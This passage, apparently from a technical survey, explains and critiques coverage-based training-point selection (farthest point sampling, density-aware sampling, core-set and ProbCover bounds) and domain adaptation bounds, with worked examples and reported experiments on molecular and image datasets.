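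They also checked the assumption that nearby molecules have similar labels by correlating the distance between features with the difference between labels across all pairs of molecules. The correlation was 0.15 on QM7, 0.22 on QM8 and 0.27 on QM9. These correlations are weak but apparently sufficient. They then predicted three other properties of the QM8 molecules from the same features. For the energy of the second transition, the correlation was 0.28 and FPS again reduced the largest error. For the two oscillator strengths, which describe how strongly a molecule absorbs light, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.03, and FPS did not reduce the largest error much, though it did no worse than random sampling. Six properties are too few to set a threshold, but the pattern is what one would expect from the bound.

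The test favours FPS in one respect, because molecules selected for labelling drop out of the test set. The most isolated molecules are the hardest to predict, and FPS removes them early, whereas random sampling leaves nearly all of them in. The comparison is fair if the goal is to complete the labels of a fixed pool. But if the model will also be used on molecules from outside the pool, some of those will be isolated too, and the largest error on them could be much higher than in the experiments.

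### Labels spent on isolated points

An example shows why such a large gain in the worst case brings so little on average. Suppose a pool has 950 points spread evenly along a segment of length 0.8 and 50 isolated points, each at a distance of about 1 from everything else, and the error at a point equals its distance from the nearest labelled point. With 51 labels, FPS starting in the middle of the segment uses its remaining 50 labels on the isolated points. Random sampling selects two or three isolated points and puts the rest of the labels on the segment.

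| Rule | Isolated points labelled | Mean error on unlabelled points | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPS | 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Random sampling | 2 or 3 | 0.06 | about 1 |

FPS cuts the largest error by more than half but more than triples the mean, because it uses 98% of the labels on 5% of the pool. With 100 labels, it would have both the lower largest error and the lower mean, because it would run out of isolated points and use the other 50 labels on the segment. Real pools, however, thin out gradually, so FPS always has more points on the fringe to select.

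Climaco and Garcke found the same tendency among the molecules. Each collection has a few molecules whose nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as average. With a budget of 1%, FPS selected molecules from the whole range, including these isolated ones, while the other rules selected mostly from the crowded middle. They then used FPS for the first 2% of the pool and random sampling after that. The largest error was about the same as with FPS throughout. FPS therefore provides most of its benefit by the time the isolated molecules are labelled, and the remaining labels can be used for other purposes.

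The drawback of selecting points at the fringe of the data is clearer when predicting forces within molecules. For each of benzene, uracil and malonaldehyde, Climaco and Garcke took 100,000 snapshots of the moving molecule and selected between 100 and 1,000 of them to train a kernel method that predicts the force on every atom. FPS lowered the largest error for all three molecules. The mean error did not improve much, and for malonaldehyde it was consistently higher than with random sampling. Their theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to predicting a single number per molecule, whereas a force field has three numbers per atom.

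*Gradient-Guided Furthest Point Sampling for Robust Training Set Selection* (2025) traces the problem to relaxed shapes. A molecule spends much of its time near equilibrium, where the snapshots look alike. FPS selects too few of these snapshots and too many strained shapes, so the trained model makes large errors on relaxed shapes. The paper's method selects points using both distance and the size of the energy gradient (the strength of the forces), and changes how the gradient counts as selection proceeds. This lowered errors for both relaxed and strained shapes. The method needs gradients for the whole pool before selection starts, so it is better suited to chemists who already have forces, perhaps from a faster calculation, than to those who have only features.

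FPS can also make kernel regression more numerically stable. Fitting the model means solving equations with a matrix of similarities between training points, and two nearly identical points produce two nearly identical rows. The condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the solution amplifies small errors. For two points with similarity $s$ it is $(1+s)/(1-s)$, which is 19 at $s=0.9$ and 199 at $s=0.99$. FPS avoids near-duplicates because the points it selects are never closer together than the fill distance just before it added the last point. On QM7 and QM8 the condition number was almost ten times lower than with the other selection rules. On QM9 it was lower only for budgets up to about 7%. Regularisation, which most users apply, removed the difference on QM9 but not on QM7 or QM8.

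### Density-aware sampling

Climaco and Garcke (2025), in *Density-Aware Farthest Point Sampling*, set out to lower the mean error with a similar greedy rule. Let $p$ be the density of the data, $q$ the density of the training points, and $d(x)$ the distance from $x$ to its nearest training point. Their weighted fill distance is

$$W=\sup_x\; d(x)\left(1-\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

A gap in coverage counts fully in a region with no training points, and counts less as the region's share of the training points approaches its share of the data. If a region holds 90% of the data and 45% of the training points, its gaps count half as much. A region with more than its share of the training points doesn't contribute.

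The new bound concerns the expected error over the data distribution. Subtract the expected error under $q$ from the expected error under $p$. The difference is the local error times $p-q$, added up over all $x$. Places where $q$ exceeds $p$ can only reduce this sum, so we may leave them out. In the other places, the earlier argument limits the local error to $(\lambda_m+\lambda_y)\,d(x)+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\mathcal L}$. Collecting terms gives

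$$\mathbb E_p[\ell]\le(\lambda_m+\lambda_y)\,W+(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\mathcal L})\,\pi+\mathbb E_q[\ell],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a point drawn from $q$ lands where $q$ exceeds $p$. Only $W$ can be estimated without labels, so Climaco and Garcke try to minimise it and assume that the model does well enough on the training distribution for the other terms to be negligible.

Estimating $W$ requires densities, which are hard to estimate from a few points with many features, so the algorithm uses a count instead. For each candidate, it counts the pool points that are no farther away than the nearest selected point, up to a maximum of $k$. The count includes the candidate itself and that selected point. The algorithm then selects the candidate with the highest score, which is the count times the distance to the nearest selected point. Suppose one candidate, in a sparse region,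 is at distance 3 from its nearest selected point and has one other pool point closer to it. Its count is 3 and its score is 9. Another candidate, in a crowded region, is at distance 0.5 and has 38 other pool points closer to it, so its count is 40 and its score is 20. FPS would select the first candidate, while the density-aware rule selects the second.

Early counts are unreliable, so plain FPS selects the first $u$ points. For $u=0$, Climaco and Garcke prove that the largest score left at the end is at most $2k$ times the smallest possible. With their usual $k=100$, this factor is 200, compared with 2 for FPS, so the guarantee is of little practical help.

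The experiments used the same three collections with budgets of 5% to 20%, and FPS selected the initial 3% of the pool. With both models, the density-aware rule generally had a lower mean error than random sampling, FPS, facility location and k-medoids++. The advantage was clearest on QM8 and QM9 and at budgets above 5%. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large errors more weight, and on that measure FPS came close to the density-aware rule on QM7 and at the larger budgets on QM8.

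Further tests used a different kernel and covered 990 concrete mixtures, 10,000 simulated power grids and 21,700 QM8 molecules. They also included Twinning, a rule that selects a subset statistically similar to the rest of the pool. The density-aware rule had the lowest mean error at all four budgets on all three datasets, except at 5% on QM8, where Twinning did better. The density-aware rule's maximum error was always the lowest or second lowest, with FPS as the main rival. Twinning usually had the second-lowest mean error, but its maximum error was the highest on concrete at 5% and the second highest on QM8 at every budget. Matching the distribution alone therefore gives a low average error but protects poorly against large errors.

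The density-aware rule remains weak at small budgets. On 24,000 molecules from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds, it had higher mean errors than random sampling and k-medoids++ at a 5% budget, and it did worse the more points FPS chose at the start. From 10% upwards, it beat all the ordinary rules for every starting share of FPS points between 0 and 3%. At 5%, reducing $k$ from 300 to 30 also clearly raised the error, but changing it to 290 or 310 made no difference.

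### Bound or density

These results fit the new bound, but the bound probably doesn't explain them. Random sampling draws training points from the same distribution as the data, so $q=p$ and both $W$ and $\pi$ are zero. The bound then reduces to the trivial claim that the expected error is at most itself. Random sampling therefore already minimises what the density-aware rule is meant to minimise, yet the density-aware rule usually beats it. The assumption that $\mathbb E_q[\ell]$ is negligible obscures this problem, because for random sampling that term is the whole error on new cases.

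The algorithm also departs from the bound's weights. With 5% of the pool selected, the estimated weight $1-q/p$ equals $1-20/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the count. It is negative when the count is below 20, so Climaco and Garcke replaced it with the count. Both weights rank locations in the same order, but the algorithm multiplies the weight by distance, which can change the selection. For example, a candidate at distance 1 with a count of 80 scores 80, and one at distance 1.8 with a count of 40 scores 72, so the algorithm selects the nearer one. With the bound's weights, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.90, and it would select the farther one.

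A better explanation comes from an experiment in which every rule started with the same 3% from FPS and then chose the remaining points by its own method. The early coverage lowered the mean error of random sampling, facility location and k-medoids++ on all three molecular collections and with both models. Part of the density-aware rule's advantage over the ordinary versions therefore comes from labelling the fringe first. The density-aware rule still had the lowest mean error in most comparisons with the modified rules, but not on QM7 with the neural network, where one of them beat it, or on QM9 at 5%. The rest presumably comes from placing more points where there is more data while keeping them apart. Random sampling also follows the density, but by chance it leaves some gaps and selects some near-duplicates.

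This would make the density-aware rule a good heuristic with a loose justification. A direct test would be to draw many training sets of the same size and check whether those with a smaller estimated weighted fill distance have a lower mean error. Comparing a few selection rules would not establish this, because the rules also differ in other ways.

### Which rule to use

FPS suits a chemist who has a fixed pool, a budget to label a few per cent of it, and a project that one badly wrong prediction could seriously harm. For example, if a screening project will synthesise the molecule predicted to be best, a large error on an unusual molecule can put it at the top of the list. The experiments suggest stopping FPS after about 2% of the pool (2,600 molecules in QM9) and spending the rest of the budget another way.

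The density-aware rule is the better choice for an engineer who can label 10% or more of the data and cares mainly about average accuracy but doesn't want to neglect unusual cases. Climaco and Garcke advise choosing a larger share of the points by FPS at the start if the largest error is the main concern, and a smaller share if accuracy where the data are dense matters more. Computing time is rarely an obstacle, since selecting 26,000 molecules from QM9 took about 16 minutes. If less than 5% can be labelled and average accuracy matters most, random sampling is hard to beat and needs no tuning.

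It is worth checking first whether distance in the features correlates with difference in the property, since this correlation separated the successes of FPS from its failures on QM8. Labelling 100 random molecules gives 4,950 pairs, enough for a rough estimate. If the correlation is near zero, better features will probably help more than a better selection rule. The same 100 molecules can later serve as a test set if they stay out of training. Molecules selected by FPS would distort the estimate of typical error because they over-represent the fringe.

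## Choosing training points by coverage in classification

Photographs are often plentiful, but labelling them takes human time, so developers of image classifiers, like the chemists, must choose which ones to label. Many have used farthest point sampling, which this field calls core-set selection or k-center. Climaco and Garcke's bound for regression limits the largest error in the pool, whereas the core-set bound limits the average loss, though it also depends on the largest distance. Reducing that distance should therefore lower the typical error, which experiments can test.

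### The core-set bound

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, split a network's expected loss into three parts. These are the difference between its expected loss and its average loss on the pool, its training loss, and the difference between its average loss on the pool and on the labelled points. They assumed that the first two are small and bounded the third, the core-set gap. For a pool of $N$ points with fill distance $h$ and a model with zero training loss, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, at most

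$$h\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta LC)+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ the number of classes. The constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how much the loss and the class probabilities change per unit of distance.

The proof compares each pool point $x_i$ with its nearest labelled point $x_j$, at distance $d_i$. Let $\eta_c(x)$ be the probability that a case with features $x$ belongs to class $c$. The expected loss at $x_i$ is the sum of $\eta_c(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,c)$ over the classes. Replacing the probabilities at $x_i$ by those at $x_j$ changes each of the $C$ terms by at most $\lambda_\eta L d_i$, and replacing the losses then changes the sum by at most $\lambda_\ell d_i$. So

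$$\sum_c\eta_c(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,c)\le\sum_c\eta_c(x_j)\,\ell(x_j,c)+(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta LC)\,d_i.$$

The sum on the right is the expected loss at a labelled point, which the proof assumes is zero. The proof then replaces every $d_i$ with the largest one, $h$, although averaging over the pool would give a bound in terms of the mean distance. The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for randomness in the labels.

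Only $h$ can be computed before labelling, so Sener and Savarese chose the points that make it small. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains photographed digits. They started from randomly chosen images, added labels in large batches and retrained the network after each batch. Core-set selection gave higher accuracy than random sampling and all the other rules they tried. Replacing the greedy rule with a slower solver that looks for a smaller fill distance raised accuracy slightly more. But the solver could also leave about one image in 10,000 uncovered, so the gain may come partly from ignoring outliers.

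However, the constants in the bound can be very large. For a network with 16 layers and 10 classes, the formula that Sener and Savarese derive gives a $\lambda_\ell$ of almost 20,000 when the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 2. The formula also applies to a different loss from the one they used in training. The method worked in their experiments, but this doesn't show that the bound is the reason.

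### Zero risk and mean distance

Equilbey checked this proof in November 2026 and found that zero training loss is not enough for its last step. The loss at a labelled point must be zero for every class the point could have had, not just for the label it received. Suppose that every label is a coin flip, each candidate model predicts a single class for all inputs, and only one point has a label. The model that predicts this label everywhere has zero training loss. Nothing varies with distance, so $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ are zero, and for 10,000 points and $\gamma=0.05$ the formula gives 0.012, but the true gap is about 0.5. With zero–one loss, the bound holds only if the labels of the selected points are not random, which excludes ambiguous images.

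If those labels are deterministic, Equilbey can drop the assumption of zero training loss and keep the mean distance $\bar d$:

$$\hat R_{\text{pool}}\le\hat R_{\text{cell}}+(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta L)\,\bar d+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

$\hat R_{\text{cell}}$ is the training loss with each labelled point weighted in proportion to the number of pool points nearest to it. The factor $C$ disappears because the proof adds the full loss $L$ only when a pool point's label differs from that of its nearest labelled point, which happens with probability at most $\lambda_\eta d_i$. This weakens Sener and Savarese's explanation that their gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 because the bound depends on the number of classes.

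One selection can have a smaller maximum distance than another but a larger mean distance. In the earlier pool with 50 isolated points, this was true of FPS compared with random sampling.

A third bound keeps even more of the proof but needs the labels of the whole pool. Let $\tau$ be the share of pool points whose nearest labelled point has a different label, which Equilbey calls the impurity. It equals the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the label of the nearest labelled one. Then

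$$|\hat R_{\text{pool}}-\hat R_{\text{cell}}|\le\lambda_\ell\,\bar d_{\text{pure}}+L\tau,$$

where $\bar d_{\text{pure}}$ counts only the distances of points whose nearest labelled point has the same label, still divided by $N$.

### When the bounds are informative

For deterministic labels, Equilbey works out how fine the coverage must be for a bound to be informative, meaning below $L$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two pool points of different classes. Between these two points a class probability goes from 0 to 1, so $\lambda_\eta$ is at least $1/\Delta$. The original bound can therefore be informative only if $h<\Delta/C$. Without the factor $C$, the condition is $h<\Delta$. Under this condition, every pool point is closer to a labelled point of its own class than to any point of another class, so the nearest-neighbour rule already labels the whole pool correctly. The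 mean-distance bound requires $\bar d<\Delta$, which is easier to satisfy because a few isolated points hardly affect the mean.

Equilbey measured these distances on 1,297 small images of handwritten digits and on 2,000 images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST tests used eight distances, four of them based on features that a network had learned from other labelled images.

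| Pool and distance | Δ | Δ/C | Smallest distance between two pool points | Labels k-center needs for h < Δ | Labels k-medoids needs for mean distance < Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 54% of pool | 7% |
| MNIST, pixels | 3.78 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 90% | 28% |
| MNIST, features learned from 5,000 labels | 5.71 | 0.57 | 1.72 | 88% | 28% |

In every row, $\Delta/C$ is smaller than the distance between the two closest pool points, so the original bound becomes informative only once every point has a label.

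The experiments used at most 148 labels, or 11% of the digits and 7% of the MNIST images. K-medoids brought the mean distance below $\Delta$ on the digits at the largest budget, but the bound was still uninformative because $\lambda_\ell\bar d$ was too large. No bound computed without the pool's labels was informative in any run on the image pools. Even the bound that uses those labels was very loose. For k-center with 148 labels and pixel distances on MNIST, the difference it limits was 0.32, while the bound was 3.97 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The distance term contributed 3.67 and the impurity 0.30.

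### Whether the fill distance ranks selections correctly

Loose bounds can still rank selections correctly. Equilbey checks this with the measure described earlier, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders, and calls it misalignment. A tie counts as one half. Each pair consists of two training sets chosen by different rules from the same pool, with the same initial labels and budget. A misalignment clearly above one half means that the training set with the smaller fill distance usually has the larger gap. A value near one half is harder to interpret because the two training sets may be equally good.

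Besides the two image pools, the tests included 600 points from two overlapping normal distributions in the plane. Each run began with labels for 20 random points and added between 8 and 128 more, using random sampling, k-center or a greedy form of k-medoids, which at each step adds the point that most reduces the mean distance. Equilbey then fitted a logistic regression and repeated each test 50 times.

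Selections with a smaller fill distance had a larger gap on the overlapping classes and on MNIST pixels, but a smaller gap on the digits at larger budgets. The result on the digits is weak evidence of a better classifier, because the differences in gap between k-center and random sampling there came from the training loss, while the losses on the pool were almost equal. For example, two models with a pool loss of 0.30 and training losses of 0.10 and 0.20 have gaps of 0.20 and 0.10, but neither is better on the pool. Even perfect control of the gap would therefore not ensure a better classifier.

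With 148 labels on MNIST, k-center had a smaller fill distance but a larger mean distance than random sampling in all 50 repetitions, under all eight distances. As in regression, it labelled many isolated points. It also gave lower accuracy than random sampling under the four distances that didn't rely on learned features. K-medoids had lower impurity and test error than random sampling on both image pools, under every distance. On the overlapping classes, where points of different classes often lie side by side, the choice of rule made little difference.

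On the image pools, impurity nearly always matched the ranking by test error best. Computing it requires labels, but k-medoids seems to reduce it indirectly by placing labelled points close to most of the pool. Sener and Savarese found k-medoids ineffective and suggested that cluster centres tend to lie where the initial random sample is already dense. The greedy version avoids much of this duplication because it measures distances from the points already labelled.

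### Retraining the network

K-center does better against random sampling when the distances improve during labelling. Equilbey trained a network with one hidden layer from scratch after each of five batches and used distances in that layer to choose the next batch. K-center was now more accurate than random sampling on MNIST at every budget. On the digits, its test error advantage over random sampling at the largest budget grew from 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. K-medoids also beat random sampling on both pools, by 3.1 points on the digits.

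Sener and Savarese also retrained their network between batches, so this result is consistent with their success. It doesn't support their explanation, because the fill distance still did not rank the gaps consistently on MNIST. The bounds that need no pool labels were still uninformative in every run. The bound with impurity became informative in 195 of 750 runs on the digits and in 2 of 750 on MNIST.

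The study is small, with at most 148 examples in a training set and one neural network, which has 128 hidden units. Equilbey notes that deeper networks trained on larger pools may behave differently. The result on ranking depends partly on the loss. With zero–one loss and features learned from 5,000 labels, the fill distance agreed with the gap more often than not. But the geometric conditions for an informative bound don't depend on the model, and anyone with a labelled benchmark can check them.

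### Few labels and many labels

Much of the disagreement over k-center comes from the number of labels. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, analysed the nearest-neighbour rule with balls of a fixed radius $\delta$ around the labelled points. Call a ball pure if every point in it has the same label as its centre. The rule can make mistakes only on points outside all the balls around labelled points, or on points whose own ball is impure. Its error is therefore at most

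$$\big(1-P_{\text{covered}}\big)+\big(1-\pi(\delta)\big),$$

where $P_{\text{covered}}$ is the share of cases inside a ball around a labelled point and $\pi(\delta)$ is the share of cases whose own ball is pure.

Suppose that 95% of balls are pure at a small radius and 20% at a large one. A few labels might cover 60% of the cases at the small radius, which gives a bound of 0.45. Covering every case with the same number of labels would require the large radius, which gives a bound of 0.80. With thousands of labels, the small radius may cover every case, which lowers the bound to 0.05. Requiring full coverage, as k-center does, therefore makes sense only with many labels.

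When labels are few, Yehuda and colleagues fix the radius and maximise coverage instead. Their method, ProbCover, repeatedly selects the point with the most uncovered points within distance $\delta$. This greedy rule covers at least 63% as many points as the best possible selection. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12, ProbCover with a radius of 1 starts with 1 or 2, either of which covers half the points. FPS starting from 0 selects 12 next.

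To set the radius $\delta$ without labels, Yehuda and colleagues group the images into as many clusters as there are classes, treat the clusters as provisional labels, and take the largest radius at which at least 95% of the balls are pure. The method requires features in which similar images lie close together, usually from a network trained on the unlabelled pool. When ProbCover used distances between raw pixels instead, the trained classifiers were much less accurate.

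On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, ProbCover was more accurate than core-set selection. When 1,000 labels were added to 1,000 random ones, only ProbCover clearly improved on random sampling. When 5,000 were added to 5,000 random ones, core-set selection improved on random sampling and ProbCover was the least effective. This last setting is close to the one in which core-set selection first succeeded, while Equilbey's study, with 148 labels, is closer to the 100-label setting.

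*DCoM* (2024) shows the size of the gains from that period on two image collections with 100 classes each. With 600 labels on the first, random sampling reached 10.7% accuracy, ProbCover 15.9% and the paper's new method 16.7%. On the second, the new method reached 10.6% with 400 labels, compared with 6.6% for random sampling, and 44.1% with 5,000 labels, compared with 39.3%, so the ratio between them fell from about 1.6 to 1.1. In one comparison in *Deep Active Learning* (2024), core-set selection and random sampling stayed within one percentage point of each other between 1,000 and 7,000 labels, while accuracy rose from about 7% to 35%.

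Later work mostly changed how to count coverage. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) lets coverage fade with distance instead of ending at a fixed radius. This made the results much less sensitive to the settings, and the method outperformed earlier ones on several image benchmarks with few labels. A variant of k-medoids can also optimise this kind of coverage, which is consistent with Equilbey's results. Theoretical work still uses the two original formulations, for example in *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026).

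### When choosing points does worse than random sampling

Selecting informative points can also hurt accuracy for reasons unrelated to coverage. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, studied the common rule of labelling the points closest to the current decision boundary. They proved that for linear classifiers with far fewer labels than features, this rule can do worse than random sampling, even when the labels contain no noise and even when the rule uses the true boundary.

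Points near the boundary carry a weak signal but as much noise as any others, and a rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the sign of one feature determines the label, another 1,000 features are independent noise with variance 1, and the 100 labelled points lie at distance $m$ from the true boundary. The maximum-margin classifier then gives the noise features a combined weight of about $\sqrt{1000/100}/m$ times that of the informative feature. With $m=2$, this ratio is 1.6, and the classifier misclassifies about 10% of new cases at distance 2. If the rule selects points at distance 0.1, the ratio is 32, and the classifier misclassifies 47% of the same cases.

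Țifrea and colleagues compared the rules on 15 tabular datasets from areas such as finance, chemistry and ecology. They removed every training example that a linear classifier couldn't fit, which should have helped the boundary rule. Random sampling still beat it on most datasets over a wide range of budgets. On nine datasets, the boundary rule's typical best-case gain was smaller than its typical worst-case loss. Core-set selection usually beat the boundary rule but was still often worse than random sampling, which may be partly because it can also select points near the boundary. Removing the quarter or half of the pool closest to the boundary markedly improved the boundary rule. Developers can't do exactly the same in practice, because it requires a boundary learned from all the labels. Avoiding points near the current estimate of the boundary didn't help.

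Even someone who knows every label in advance cannot always choose a small training set that gives low error. *Data Selection for ERMs* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2025) considers data with $d$ features that some linear classifier separates perfectly. Some choice of $d+1$ points is always enough for the maximum-margin classifier to label the whole dataset correctly. With $d$ points or fewer, even the best selection leaves an error close to one half on some datasets. Real datasets are rarely that difficult, but with 1,000 features and 100 labelled points, no general guarantee can rule out such an error.

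### Selecting a subset for an uncertain test distribution

Core-set selection can also shrink a training set that already has labels, to save storage or computing time. Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*, also require the resulting classifier to work under any moderate change in the distribution of inputs. They represent such a change by reweighting the examples within a fixed limit. Retraining on every subset under every reweighting is impossible, so they minimise an upper bound on the worst-case validation error.

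The method trains one regularised linear or kernel classifier on all the data. For any smaller subset and any weights on its examples, it then computes the duality gap $G$, an upper limit on how far the original model's objective on the weighted subset is from the optimum. With regularisation strength $\lambda$, retraining can move the parameters by at most $\sqrt{2G/\lambda}$. The bound counts a validation point as an error unless it is so far on the correct side of the boundary that no movement of this size could change its classification. The share of points counted as errors then replaces the error rate $p$ in the earlier formula for the worst case over a divergence ball. If that share is 10% and the squared changes in the validation weights may average at most 0.04, the bound is 0.16. To select a subset, the algorithm repeatedly drops the training example whose removal gives the smallest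 worst-case $G$. It therefore tends to keep the examples needed to reproduce the original model.

On five tabular datasets with 270 to 1,000 examples, training on subsets chosen in this way gave higher accuracy under the worst reweighting than training on subsets chosen by k-center, random sampling or two other rules. Tanaka and colleagues also used features from a fixed network to select from 40,000 CIFAR-10 images of vehicles and animals, then trained ResNet-50 on the selection. Their method generally did better than six alternatives, though the guarantee doesn't cover a network that learns its own features.

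These comparisons are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because Hu and colleagues showed that a classifier scoring better under the worst reweighting also has a lower ordinary validation error. The experiments show that the method picks good subsets, but showing that it picks robust ones would require a test on data with a natural shift.

The guarantee also depends heavily on regularisation. With weak regularisation, the guaranteed accuracy was high with all the data and no shift, but collapsed after a few deletions or a slight change in weights. Stronger regularisation kept the guarantee informative for more deletions and larger shifts, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower. With very strong regularisation, the classifier performed poorly even when trained on the full dataset.

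## Matching two domains and choosing a path between them

A developer who can't get labels from a new domain can often collect unlabelled inputs from it, such as scans from a new hospital. Domain adaptation combines these inputs from the new domain, called the target, with labelled examples from a familiar domain, called the source. Some methods make the two domains look alike to the model, and others move the model from source to target through intermediate domains. Both reduce a distance between domains that appears in a bound on the target error, so they work only if the error falls along with the distance.

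### The transfer bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no classifiers under zero–one loss. Apart from a term for sampling error, every candidate model $f$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(f)\le R_{\text{src}}(f)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

The term $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate models, between how often the two models disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate can reach.

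The proof compares $f$ with the candidate $f^*$ that reaches this smallest sum. Wherever $f$ is wrong in the target, either $f^*$ is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $f^*$ plus their disagreement rate in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most $\tfrac12 d$. In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 0.05, a half-distance of 0.10 and $\lambda=0.04$, the target error is at most 0.19.

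The total variation distance used earlier would also give a bound, but nobody can estimate it reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences between domains that could not cause errors in any candidate model. Ben-David and colleagues' distance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. The estimate still takes a lot of data. For models with a VC dimension of 10, at a confidence level of 95%, the bound's allowance for sampling error is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each domain and 0.07 with a million.

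$\lambda$ cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs, because it includes a target error. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if $\lambda$ is large, no candidate does well in both domains, so training on the source can't be expected to work on the target. If $\lambda$ is small, the bound depends mainly on the source error and the distance between the domains. Methods that match domains assume $\lambda$ is small and minimise these two terms.

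### Matched features and reversed labels

These methods usually train a network to compute features that have the same distribution in both domains. One common technique adds a second network that predicts the domain from the features, and trains the first network to increase the second network's error. But $\lambda$ depends on the features, so matching their distributions can raise $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that matched features and a small source error don't guarantee a small target error.

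Its counterexample has one input variable. In the source, the input is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. In the target, the input is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to source inputs and subtracting 1 from target inputs gives a feature that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so they match perfectly. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and 1 below 0.5 in the target. Any model that uses this feature is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a model with no source error gets every target case wrong.

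A different feature, which replaces each target input $x$ with $2-x$, would have worked. It also matches the domains perfectly, and the label is now 1 above 0.5 in both.

| Feature | Source error | Half-distance | λ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, best model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target shifted by −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target reflected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

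The bound is correct in every row, but a developer can see only the source error and the half-distance. Both are zero for the shifted feature and for the reflected feature, and no amount of unlabelled data would let the developer distinguish the two.

When the classes have different proportions in the two domains, matching does harm however one does it. The 2019 paper also proves lower limits on the sum of the two errors, and for yes-or-no labels a limit of this kind follows from counting. Suppose half of the source patients are ill but only 10% of the target patients. If the features match exactly, the model calls the same share $p$ of patients ill in both places. Its error is at least $|p-0.5|$ in the source and at least $|p-0.1|$ in the target, so the two add up to at least 0.4. A model that is perfect in the source will raise false alarms for at least 40% of target patients. More generally,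 if the shares of ill patients are $\pi_{\text{src}}$ and $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ and the features are a total variation distance $\tau$ apart, then

$$R_{\text{src}}(f)+R_{\text{tgt}}(f)\ge|\pi_{\text{src}}-\pi_{\text{tgt}}|-\tau.$$

Low error in both hospitals therefore requires a $\tau$ of nearly 0.4 or more, so a method that drives $\tau$ to zero is reducing a quantity that should stay large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* suggests developing methods that align the domains class by class instead, which requires target labels or at least guesses at them.

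### Gradual self-training

Self-training uses the model's own guesses. The model labels the target inputs, then trains on those labels as if they were correct. If the target is far from the source, many of the guesses are wrong and the model learns its own mistakes. Kumar, Ma and Liang proposed in 2020 to go through intermediate domains, for which the developer needs only unlabelled inputs. With $n$ inputs from domain $t$, the model from the previous step supplies the labels for the next one:

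$$f_t=\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(x_i),f_{t-1}(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose class 0 sits at −1 on a line and class 1 at 1, with the decision boundary halfway between them at 0. Over time both classes drift 3 units to the right, to 2 and 4. The old boundary then assigns everything to class 1 and is wrong half of the time. Retraining on the labels it assigns can't help, because they no longer distinguish the classes. But if the developer has inputs from every 0.75 units of drift, the classes first move to −0.25 and 1.75, and the old boundary still labels them correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 0.75, and after three more such steps it reaches 3, halfway between the drifted classes. The method fails if any step is longer than 1, because class 0 then crosses the boundary before retraining.

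This works only if retraining moves the boundary, which the formula doesn't require. The old model fits its own labels perfectly, so it is always one of the solutions. In the example, the boundary moves because we assumed a training method that places it halfway between the classes. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found that regularisation such as early stopping and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) was important for success in practice.

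### Path length and the number of steps

Kumar and colleagues' original bound multiplies the error by more than 2 at every step. A source error of 1% could become 64% after six steps, and after seven the bound is uninformative. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication by addition. For $T$ steps, the last of which reaches the target, they proved that

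$$R_{\text{tgt}}(f_T)\le R_{\text{src}}(f_0)+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the path. The term $T/\sqrt n$ is the error that builds up because each step learns from only $n$ inputs. The last term falls as the total amount of data grows, and its tilde means that it omits logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes limits on how steeply the loss and the models' outputs can change.

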